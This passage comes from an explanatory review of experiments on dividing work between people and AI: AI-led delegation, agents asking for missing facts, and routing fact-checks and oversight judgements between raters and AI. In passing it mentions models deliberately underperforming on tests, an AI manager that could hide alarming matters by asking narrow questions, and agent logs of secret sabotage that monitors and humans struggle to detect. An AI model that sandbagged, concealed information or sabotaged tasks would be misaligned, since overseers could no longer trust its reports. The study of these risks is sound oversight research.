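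The 146 people classified all 100 images unaided, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards, so the AI never assigned them any work. The 87% is based on real answers, but it can't show how people would behave under an AI manager, or how well they would do if they saw only hard images.

The AI was right on 98.6% of the images it kept. This and the other figures imply that it kept about 70 images, got one of them wrong, and passed on about 30. People got a little under 60% of those right, well below their usual accuracy, but the AI would have got only about a quarter right. Perfect assignment would have given an accuracy of 89.9%, so the rule gained 10 of the 13 points available. It could do this because the scores were excellent at separating the images the AI got right from those it got wrong.

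The experiment may overstate what the people contributed. They chose among ten categories, while the classifier chose among 1,000. The right category was among its top five predictions for 94 of the 100 images, so giving it the same list of ten might have corrected some of its errors without human help.

### Why people delegated badly

The people who could delegate did not outperform those who worked alone by a statistically significant margin. On the easier images, they delegated more often as difficulty rose, but on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people got right, their delegation rate had no clear relation to difficulty. They sent the AI many images they could have got right themselves and kept many they got wrong.

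Fügener and colleagues then tried to teach people which images they were bad at classifying. In a second study, 604 new participants classified 50 images, and half of them learned after each one whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. Those allowed to delegate during the next 50 images handed over 20% of them if they had received this feedback and 19% if they hadn't. Their accuracy was 77% with feedback and 76% without. This study assigned feedback at random, unlike those that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, and found no benefit. But participants never saw the AI's answers, so the result leaves open whether people could learn when the AI is reliable.

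The third study, with 453 people, tested a strategy for delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image they weren't fully certain about, and for another group the system did this automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% without a strategy to 34% with the advice and 33% with the automatic rule. Accuracy rose only from 75% to 77% and 78%, about the same as the AI alone.

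The strategy did not help more because people's certainty was a poor guide on the hard images, which mattered most. Their certainty closely followed the real difficulty of the easy images but barely changed across the hard ones, many of which they were sure they had got right. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) call this a lack of "metaknowledge", or knowledge of one's own abilities, in the published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. They reject the explanation that people dislike relying on algorithms, and the third study supports them, since participants delegated far more once someone advised them to.

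Across the three studies (1,506 participants in total), the party with the better confidence signal delegated better. That didn't necessarily make it the better manager, since a person who could see the classifier's scores could have applied the 0.717 rule just as well as the AI did.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI's delegation to people improved both their performance and their satisfaction, whether or not they knew about the delegation. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) worked out how to divide image classification when people's time is limited. In the best arrangement, the AI classifies the relatively easy images alone, people with AI help classify those on which the two are about equally good, and people classify the relatively hard ones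 alone. This arrangement depends on people having an advantage on the hard images, so if a newer model is better on those too, there may be no images left for people to classify alone.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

All of this evidence about delegation comes from image classification, where the AI gives every answer a score and a simple rule can use that score to assign the work. An AI agent working through a long task has to recognise for itself when it needs a person's help.

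Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. A database task might require the number of "quick pit stops" without defining quick. The agent could ask questions of a language model that simulated a person. This model supplied the missing information if the question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table gives the share of tasks each agent's model solved at least once in three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about.

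| Model | Queries: solved with full information | Queries: solved when it had to ask | Queries: gaps asked about | Software: solved with full information | Software: solved when it had to ask | Software: gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
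| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks exaggerates how bad the models were at asking questions, because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent that found each of four gaps 80% of the time, independently, would find all four in only 41% of attempts. The share of gaps the models asked about is a fairer measure, but it was still low. Only 26% to 57% of their questions, depending on the model and the type of task, concerned a real gap.

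When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the descriptions of query tasks and couldn't explore the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore. Most of the gaps only become apparent during the work, so a manager who divides a task at the beginning may not know which parts will need a person.

Fügener and colleagues wrote that their participants "did not know what they did not know", and *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents in almost the same words. The agents' weakness may not last, though. When the HiL-Bench researchers rewarded a smaller model during training for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work.

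In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November 2026 and also measured whether the models' questions were worth asking. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vans or assigning nurses, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. For each fact, an optimisation program calculates whether knowing it could improve the plan. Many of the facts that matter are paired with a similar one that sounds just as important but has no effect on the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects which plan is best, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not.

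When the four models were given all the facts, they produced a first plan that nobody could carry out on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the facts, this rose to between 58% and 98%. One model hardly asked anything. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered before submitting a plan, and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than someone asking indiscriminately. On a group of 17 larger tasks, this small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, which made the best first plans overall, asked about 11 questions per task in that group and learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

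Both benchmarks have harsher rules than most workplaces. The operators in Tang and colleagues' tasks answer only questions about specific things, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, whereas a helpful colleague would probably tell it most of what it needed. But simulated people can also be more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 real people played the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers then adjusted their simulation to match the people and used it to compare the four models.

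Asking for a missing fact is different from asking for a second opinion. The van scheduler lacks a fact that the operator knows, while a reviewer may have the same evidence as the AI. To ask for help with a judgement, an agent has to suspect that its own judgement is wrong, so an agent that rarely doubts itself will rarely ask. These benchmarks don't test whether agents have such doubts. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, an AI broke questions into parts and handed off any part where its confidence fell below 0.8. On long reading-comprehension questions, it handed off 0.5% of the parts.

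### What an AI manager leaves out

Fügener and colleagues accept that AI-led delegation involves a "loss of control", since the AI decides when people are needed. They also see a possible benefit, because people would spend less time on dull, easy images. The loss of control matters in practice because the AI's confident errors never reach the supervisor, who can't tell from their own workload how many there are.

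Suppose two AIs each handle 1,000 cases and pass 300 difficult ones to a person. Of the 700 cases each AI keeps, one gets 10 wrong and the other gets 100 wrong. The person might not be able to tell from the 300 cases which AI sent them. But a random sample of 100 cases that the AI kept would contain, on average, about 1.4 errors for the better AI and 14 for the worse one.

The person still has to recognise those errors. The person in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, who was right on 40% of the AI's errors, would catch five or six of the 14. But that person also disagreed with a quarter of the AI's right answers, which would add more than 20 false alarms in either sample. Someone would then have to check the disagreements with an expert or a slower method. The AI's answers can stand in the meantime, so the audit needn't lower accuracy. The audit can show how far to trust the AI, but only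 if the AI plays no part in choosing the sample.

Deliberate concealment would be harder to deal with than honest overconfidence. Tomašev and colleagues compare delegation to AI with the principal–agent problem, in which someone given a task has their own aims and may withhold information from whoever assigned it. They say most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that models have deliberately underperformed on tests and recognised when they were being tested. An AI manager also has more opportunities to conceal things, because it writes the questions as well as choosing them. It could ask a person a narrow question with a harmless answer and leave out whatever would have alarmed them.

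People may also fail to object to what they do see. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large difference in experience or rank can stop a junior crew member from speaking up. They worry that AI agents will be reluctant to challenge instructions. A person who knows that the AI is better at most of the task could easily become reluctant too. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes. An AI manager that controls the flow of requests could push a person past that limit. Research on software that already manages drivers and warehouse workers links it to stress, health risks and worse jobs, so the satisfaction in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment may not carry over to people who do this for a living.

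### Assigning the work and having the last word

These are good reasons not to give an AI manager final authority, but they don't require a person to assign every case. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as handing over authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a task. An organisation can decide on each of these separately. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, the AI was a manager only in a limited sense, because it supplied the scores while the researchers wrote the rule and set the threshold, and could have changed either.

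Someone with final authority over an AI manager could likewise raise the threshold so that people see more cases, reserve certain kinds of case for people however confident the AI is, draw random samples from the rest, and stop the system if the samples look bad. None of this requires the person to be better than the AI at the task. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people instead used their authority to decide every case, which made the results worse where the AI was better.

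Tomašev and colleagues suggest properties of a task that could help decide where to require a person's approval. One is whether anyone can undo the result. An agent can redraft an email freely but can't take back one it has sent, so sending calls for stricter control. Another is how easily someone can check the result. People can check a formal proof without much trust in whoever produced it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

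People also seem to have separate preferences about who does the work and who controls it. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) distinguish between who starts a task, who oversees it and who makes the final decision. They cite earlier research in which people were typically willing to let an AI take the initiative on unfamiliar tasks, but wanted to keep control and make the final decision themselves.

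For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of everyday tasks they would want it to do, if it could do them completely. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks. On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%. They trusted a team of a person and an AI about as much as a human worker, and trusted both more than an AI alone.

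Wheeler and colleagues found no relation between how much of a task people wanted the AI to do and how much collaboration they thought the task needed, after allowing for other factors such as trust. Many people described wanting both automation and collaboration. One wanted an AI to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour this kind of limited autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps some involvement, oversight or final say.

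The evidence that people specifically want the last word is weaker. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did, while 48% asked it to carry out the task or take some action itself. Only people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task were asked how it should do it, and some may have taken their own approval for granted, so 8.8% could well be too low. The tasks were also mostly people's own affairs, where the person approving the result is usually the one affected by it. People might want much stricter approval when an AI's mistakes would affect someone else.

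## An experiment on checking facts in AI answers

Most of the delegation experiments used tasks like classifying photographs, which don't involve supervising an AI. In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried routing on a real oversight task, in which they checked whether statements by Google's chatbot Gemini were true. Their AI checker was better at this than the people they recruited, but using both was better still. This is the clearest case so far of people improving the results of an AI that outperforms them at an oversight task.

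In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, explained why the team chose fact-checking. Chatbots' false statements are already a safety problem, and people find them hard to check. People also agree more easily on whether a statement is true than on whether an answer is good. The design was a form of sandwiching, since the AI checked facts better than the recruits but worse than experts.

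### The checker and the raters

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

The researchers made the AI checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. For a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it might find that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and conclude that the sentence is accurate.

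The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and threw out any output in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that gave that verdict became the AI's confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the confidence was 0.61. This measures how consistent the AI is, so a mistake it makes every time gets a confidence of 1.

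The human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The researchers screened the raters for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. In the first wave, 475 people did their own research online and judged the sentences without AI help. Each sentence got an average of 5.5 ratings.

### About thirty more right answers

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) The researchers then used the majority vote wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's answer everywhere else. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

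| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters' majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% (169) | 71.3% (200) |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% (1,513) | 82.2% (1,346) |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% (1,682) | 80.6% (1,546) |

The figures for confidence above 0.62 follow from the other two rows. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the raters got about 30 more right than the AI. Thirty sentences out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points, which accounts for the whole improvement.

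The routing worked partly because the AI's confidence helped predict its errors. The AI was wrong on 40% of the sentences it was unsure about and only 8% of the others. Jain and colleagues emphasise that the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, but the routing depended on discrimination, which is how well the scores separated the AI's correct judgements from its errors.

The other reason is that the raters' accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences. It was 11 points lower there than on the other sentences, while the AI's was 32 points lower. If the raters' accuracy had also been 32 points lower, they would have got only half of the doubtful sentences right, and consulting them would have reduced overall accuracy.

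The router still missed more than half of the AI's errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and 125 of those had a confidence above 0.62, so the router never used the raters' answers to them. The human work was also time-consuming. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings. The raters averaged 25 ratings an hour over the whole set, so this would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional right answer. Doubtful sentences probably take longer than average.

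Because the gain is so small, it depends heavily on the answer key being right. Every verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so if the raters and the AI disagree about a sentence and the key wrongly matches the raters, correcting it takes a point from the raters and gives one to the AI. Fifteen such corrections among the 280 would eliminate the gain. The researchers checked some of the fact-checkers' labels and found them very accurate. But trained fact-checkers are most likely to make mistakes on the doubtful sentences, and some of their mistakes may be the same as the raters'.

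Other research gives some reason to worry about this. *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) tested specialists with PhD-level expertise on claims from long research reports written by AI. Unaided, they correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of checkable claims. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of review. In these rounds, an AI checker that disagreed with a label had to submit evidence, and an auditor settled the dispute. Those claims were probably much harder than single sentences from a chatbot, so the 60.8% figure doesn't apply here. But a similar audit of the 280 sentences would be a fairly easy way to test whether the 30-sentence gain is real.

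The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. This can't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The 0.62 threshold worked again when people re-rated the sentences in a later wave, but the sentences and the AI's answers were the same, so it is unclear how well the threshold would work on new ones. The experiment covered only one task.

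### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was worse than people at judging them. They divided new and returning raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. The table compares individual raters, without majority voting, on the 280 doubtful sentences.

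| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that made raters significantly more accurate overall. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but it also led raters to repeat many AI errors they would have avoided on their own. On these 280 sentences, the opportunity was about 24% with no help and 25% with quotations, but only 18% with reasoning and verdicts.

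A rater who always copied the AI's verdict on these sentences would be right 60.5% of the time, less often than a typical rater working alone. Copying the AI would make most raters more accurate on the sentences where it is confident, but the router already uses the AI's answer for those. A designer who tested the forms of help on all 1,918 sentences might therefore choose one that makes raters less accurate on the sentences they are asked about.

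Finding the right passages seems to have been the useful part of the AI's work. Raters who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, did no better than those with no help. In the "debate" condition, raters saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides and the text was twice as long as in any other condition. Many raters may have ignored the text.

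The evidence for showing only quotations is modest. This approach beat no help with a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine forms of help compared with the same unaided group. Even if none of the nine worked, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance in up to a fifth of such experiments.

The experiment also doesn't clearly separate harmful help from harmless help. Over-reliance was statistically significant when raters saw a verdict with either the AI's confidence or its evidence and reasoning, but not when they saw the verdict alone or no verdict. However, at least one of the forms without significant over-reliance reduced accuracy on the AI's errors almost as much as a verdict with confidence did, and its effect narrowly missed significance.

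### Why people follow a wrong verdict

This happened even though the raters had read that the AI was still learning and could mislead them, and that they should use its output only as far as they thought it valid.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right. On sentences the AI had misjudged, unaided raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it, so they were probably trying harder. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. The quotations also added less when raters were offered the bonus. Raters who saw them were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, a difference that could easily be chance.

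A better explanation comes from research on automation. People often do better when a machine gathers information for them, but if it also recommends a decision, they tend to disengage, learn less about the case and miss the machine's errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain its own results, which come closest to replicating the comparison between evidence and verdicts.

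The researchers asked 162 people to check answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had extracted from three news articles. They deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants could read the full article. Others saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or only a language model's explanation of whether the answer was correct.

Participants who saw the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. Those with the three paragraphs accepted 64.7%, and those with the full article accepted 71.5%. These averages imply that people caught about 40% of the wrong answers with the explanation, compared with 81% with the paragraphs and 74% with the article. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people who saw the explanation accepted nearly all the right answers. The explanation was the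 fastest to use.

People who used the paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those with the full article. The paragraphs mainly saved time, as people took 33 seconds per answer with them and 46 with the article. People unsurprisingly relied on the explanation when they had no article to check it against, but the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment relied too much on the verdict even with the quotations in front of them.

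Evidence may limit the harm in some settings, though. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, along with two documents they could open in the same window. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation and 39% with one, which was not a significant difference. But explanations did make them less thorough, as only 55% to 57% of those with explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without.

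Every participant in that experiment saw a verdict, so the results can't show whether evidence works better without one. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of giving their own answer. This may have made it easier for them to reject the AI's verdict than it was for the raters who had to decide whether a sentence was accurate.

Another way to avoid a single recommendation is to present arguments on both sides. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who had to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the relevant provision of German criminal law. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion with a rationale. People decided faster with the single suggestion when the AI was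 right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Showing people an argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance from 61% to 75% when the answer was right, and from about 53% to 58% when it was wrong. When people saw arguments for and against, they accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. The paper concludes that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but its figures seem to support a milder claim. With only 25 people in each group, the differences on wrong answers could well be chance.

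These results are a fairly good reason not to show people a single recommendation, but they don't show that arguments on both sides are better than plain evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier experiment with 80 people, in which two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but were not significantly better than search results.

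Plain evidence can also be slanted if the AI selects it. The checker in Jain and colleagues' experiment had to quote web pages word for word, so it couldn't invent quotations, but it could still pick unrepresentative ones. It had no apparent reason to do that, and these experiments don't test an AI that has one.

Honest mistakes could cause a similar problem when the AI is confident. If nearly all of its 33 or so outputs reach the same wrong verdict, they may well rely on the same misleading sources, and its quotations from them could then mislead people too. Shi and colleagues, who have since tested routing with other forms of help, call evidence-focused assistance a "promising starting point" and want researchers to test it on confidently wrong answers.

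### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first wave. It got about 37 more sentences right, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%.

Some of this may be due to practice rather than the evidence. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many of the raters may have had practice that the first unaided raters lacked. The fairer comparison is between the groups that worked at the same time. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences by 6 points.

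The raters were more experienced by the third wave, which had about 470 people in each condition. Unaided raters individually got 74.1% of the doubtful sentences right, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Practice therefore seems to have improved accuracy slightly more than the AI's evidence had, though some of the improvement might have another cause, such as weaker raters dropping out.

Practice and evidence each helped, but experienced raters gained nothing measurable from the search results and quotations. When they saw the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. The table shows the effect on the whole system, with majority votes and the same 0.62 threshold.

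| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Experienced raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Experienced raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Experienced raters with reasoning and verdicts as well | 89.3% |
| Experienced raters with the AI's confidence too | 88.9% |

The people and the AI together beat the AI alone even with the most harmful form of help. Removing that help would have added 1.4 points, more than half of the improvement that unaided raters made over the AI alone.

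The best threshold stayed between 0.62 and 0.72 for every form of help, so the same sentences should still have gone to people, but the best way for the AI to help them had changed. In the second wave, it was worth having the AI look for evidence. By the third, raters did about as well without it, and faster, since every form of help had slowed raters in the second wave. A team that tested its raters only when they were new would have kept giving them help they no longer needed.

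## Experiments across several kinds of oversight task

Rishub Jain and colleagues used human raters to improve on an AI that was better than the raters, but they tested only one task, one AI and one pool of raters. Two teams that Jain later led tried the same across a wide range of tasks and gained far less. Three members of the second team, including Jain, work at Sampura, whose purpose is to make this kind of oversight succeed, so a lack of sympathy for the idea can't explain the result.

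### How often only the people were right

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering expert knowledge, web search, long reading passages, logic puzzles and deception by AI systems. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. About 420 people from Prolific answered the same questions, with at least three people per question, and the researchers took the majority answer as the human one. Participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI entirely, so some of the human answers may have come partly from AI. The researchers dropped one source on which GPT-5-mini got 98% right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set up the routers and 952 to test them.

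Shi and colleagues chose 3,957 questions closer to AI oversight work, such as whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI's message is deceptive, and which of two replies a user would prefer. They collected judgements from 416 people, again with a vote of three per question, and compared them with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | Shi and colleagues, Sonnet |
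|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Opportunity (only people right) | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Risk (only AI right) | 27.9% | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| People's accuracy on the AI's errors | 29% | 37% |

The two studies have almost the same ceiling, but routing is much easier in the second, where the risk is only 1.2 times the opportunity, compared with 3.1 times in the first.

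The 12.7% describes only oversight tasks that are still hard for AI, so it does not show that people had caught up with AI between the two studies. Shi and colleagues needed tasks with room for improvement, so they admitted a task only if a screening model got less than 70% of it right. They reviewed more than 40 candidates, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that AI was already too good at it. On one rejected task, finding hidden backdoors in code, the model was right 95.8% of the time, so the opportunity could not have exceeded 4.2%.

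Some of the opportunity may be luck. Suppose an AI gets 65% of a set of yes/no questions right, and a coin toss takes the place of the person's answer. The coin will be right on half of the AI's errors, so the opportunity is 17.5% and the oracle ceiling is 82.5%, higher than either ceiling in the table. Many of the real questions had more than two possible answers, so guessing can't explain all of the opportunity. But on two of Shi and colleagues' two-option tasks, judging deception and predicting which reply a user preferred, both the people and Sonnet were right only about half the time. Those two tasks supplied about a third of the opportunity in the test questions.

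The same problem affects the largest opportunity in the earlier study, by Xu and colleagues. It was 21.9%, on SHADE-Arena, a collection of logs in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its user's task. People answered only 42% of the yes/no questions about these logs correctly, and random guessing would have produced an opportunity of 21.1%. The answer key is doubtful too, because it counted a log as innocent if the agent had not completed its harmful task, so anyone who flagged a failed attempt would have been marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used logs from the same source, found one on which this seems to have happened.

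### Confidence pointed to the wrong cases

Xu and colleagues' best router got 660 of the 952 test questions right (69.3%), four more than GPT-5-mini alone (68.9%). They had planned for a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking experiment, and they estimated that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of confirming an effect as small as the one they found. It is therefore unclear whether routing helped at all.

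The router found 9 of the 85 questions that only the people got right, and must have lost about five that only the AI got right. It did badly because GPT-5-mini was least confident on the questions that both got wrong, where its confidence averaged 0.52, compared with 0.65 on those only the people got right and 0.77 on those only the AI got right. A router that starts with the AI's least confident answers therefore tends to reach the questions both get wrong before the ones only people get right. Even the best threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to only 69.5%.

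On the deception tasks, confidence was no use. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating it on 306 transcripts, and none had an AUROC above about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the transcripts had only one combined score, so these were not 39 separate tests. GPT-5-mini was right on 59% of the SHADE-Arena logs but stayed highly confident throughout. Better calibration would not have helped. Routing between the AI and unaided people gained nothing on any of the three deception tasks, although these tasks contained a third of the questions that only the people got right.

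Better scores may be possible. Shi and colleagues trained an estimator to read a model's reasoning and answer and predict whether the answer was right. They tried it with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on Xu and colleagues' questions. On the SHADE-Arena logs its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the consistency of five answers. Qwen gave the same answer all five times on 62% of those logs, so its answers on them all had the same consistency score, whether right or wrong. A hypothetical score based on whether the model's four other answers were right reached 0.90, which suggests that much of the useful information is still unused.

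In their main test, Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence score, rescaling method, and human-AI pair. They picked the best routing rule for each combination by its results on the test questions, which overstates how well routing performs. Routing still scored an average of 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI.

That comparison is demanding because nobody would know in advance whether the people or the AI would do better on a given task. Compared with using Sonnet alone, a very simple rule did raise accuracy across all 3,163 test questions, from 67.0% to 67.9%. The rule used the people's answer when they agreed with each other more than Sonnet's five answers did. But a perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the possible gain, in conditions unusually favourable to routing.

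One reason is that the signals were weak on both sides. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, Gemini's had 0.68, and agreement among the three people had 0.64. Rescaling made the AI's confidence look well calibrated across all the tasks together, but within a single task it was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points on average. One router trained on both sides' confidence never chose the people over Gemini, so it missed all 418 questions on which they could have corrected it.

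A router also needs to predict how well the people will do, and researchers have made much less progress on that. Shi and colleagues tested a score designed to do this, and its AUROC was 0.61.

### Where people were right and the AI was wrong

If confidence can't be used to find the cases, the type of question might help. Both teams read the disagreements to look for patterns. The table shows the number of cases that only one party got right, with Sonnet as the AI.

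| Task | People did better on | The AI did better on |
|---|---|---|
| Web search (Xu and colleagues) | Simple lookups of one fact | Questions that chain several facts together |
| Manipulative assistants (Xu and colleagues) | Social manipulation | Technical threats |
| Agents that may be sabotaging a task (Xu and colleagues) | Everyday signs of fraud | Harmful steps within routine operations |
| Household robot plans (Shi and colleagues) | Unsafe plans (48 to 2) | Safe plans (15 to 1) |
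| Possibly deceptive reports (Shi and colleagues) | Honest reports (31 to 2) | Deceptive reports (4 to 0) |
| Cultural knowledge (Shi and colleagues) | Questions where the AI marked several answers true (96 to 23) | Questions where it marked exactly one true (133 to 20) |
| Which reply a user preferred (Shi and colleagues) | Nearly identical replies (42 to 25) | Other pairs (75 to 28) |

The patterns in Xu and colleagues' data are plausible, but they rest on few cases. People have a lifetime's experience of being manipulated and hearing about scams, while checking every step of a long log against its instructions is tedious work that suits a machine. When people and the AI disagreed on the manipulation task, people were nearly always right about the social cases and the AI about the technical ones, but the test set had only 13 such disagreements. On most of the other tasks, people were right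 and the AI was wrong on just 5 to 14 questions.

Several of the larger patterns in Shi and colleagues' data look like differences between the thresholds that people and Sonnet used. Sonnet too often let the robot act and called honest reports deceptive. An organisation could use people to correct this, but it might get the same result by changing the AI's instructions. The cultural questions are an even clearer example. Each listed several possible answers, and exactly one was true in 1,141 of the 1,227 questions. Sending people the questions on which Sonnet marked several answers true would have gained 73 right answers, or about 6 percentage points on this task. Telling Sonnet that there is normally one true answer might have gained as many.

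The results on robot plans suggest that people can be useful even without an accurate router. If people had reviewed every plan that Sonnet accepted, with the power only to block it, they would have stopped 48 unsafe plans and 15 safe ones. That would be worthwhile if an unsafe plan does much more harm than blocking a safe one. The advantage was smaller with Gemini, where people would have stopped 20 unsafe plans and 14 safe ones. These figures rest on the unaided judgements of only 11 people.

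Shi and colleagues described Xu and colleagues' patterns to GPT-5.4-mini and had it decide whether to answer each question itself or send it to people. Averaged across the eight tasks, the score was 1.1 points lower than if the model had answered everything, a difference that could be due to chance. Routing raised the score by about 5 points on the deceptive reports but lowered it by about 7 on the cultural questions, many of which the model sent to people.

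This was not an entirely fair test of the map. Xu and colleagues had found that the AI was better at chaining facts together, but the router's instructions were to send people chains of ordinary facts they could look up. It sent them 98% of the web-search questions and lost about 4 points there. The router was also inconsistent. When the researchers added worked examples to its instructions, it switched who should solve 20 of 54 logic puzzles, classifying them as mechanical under one version and as formal reasoning under the other.

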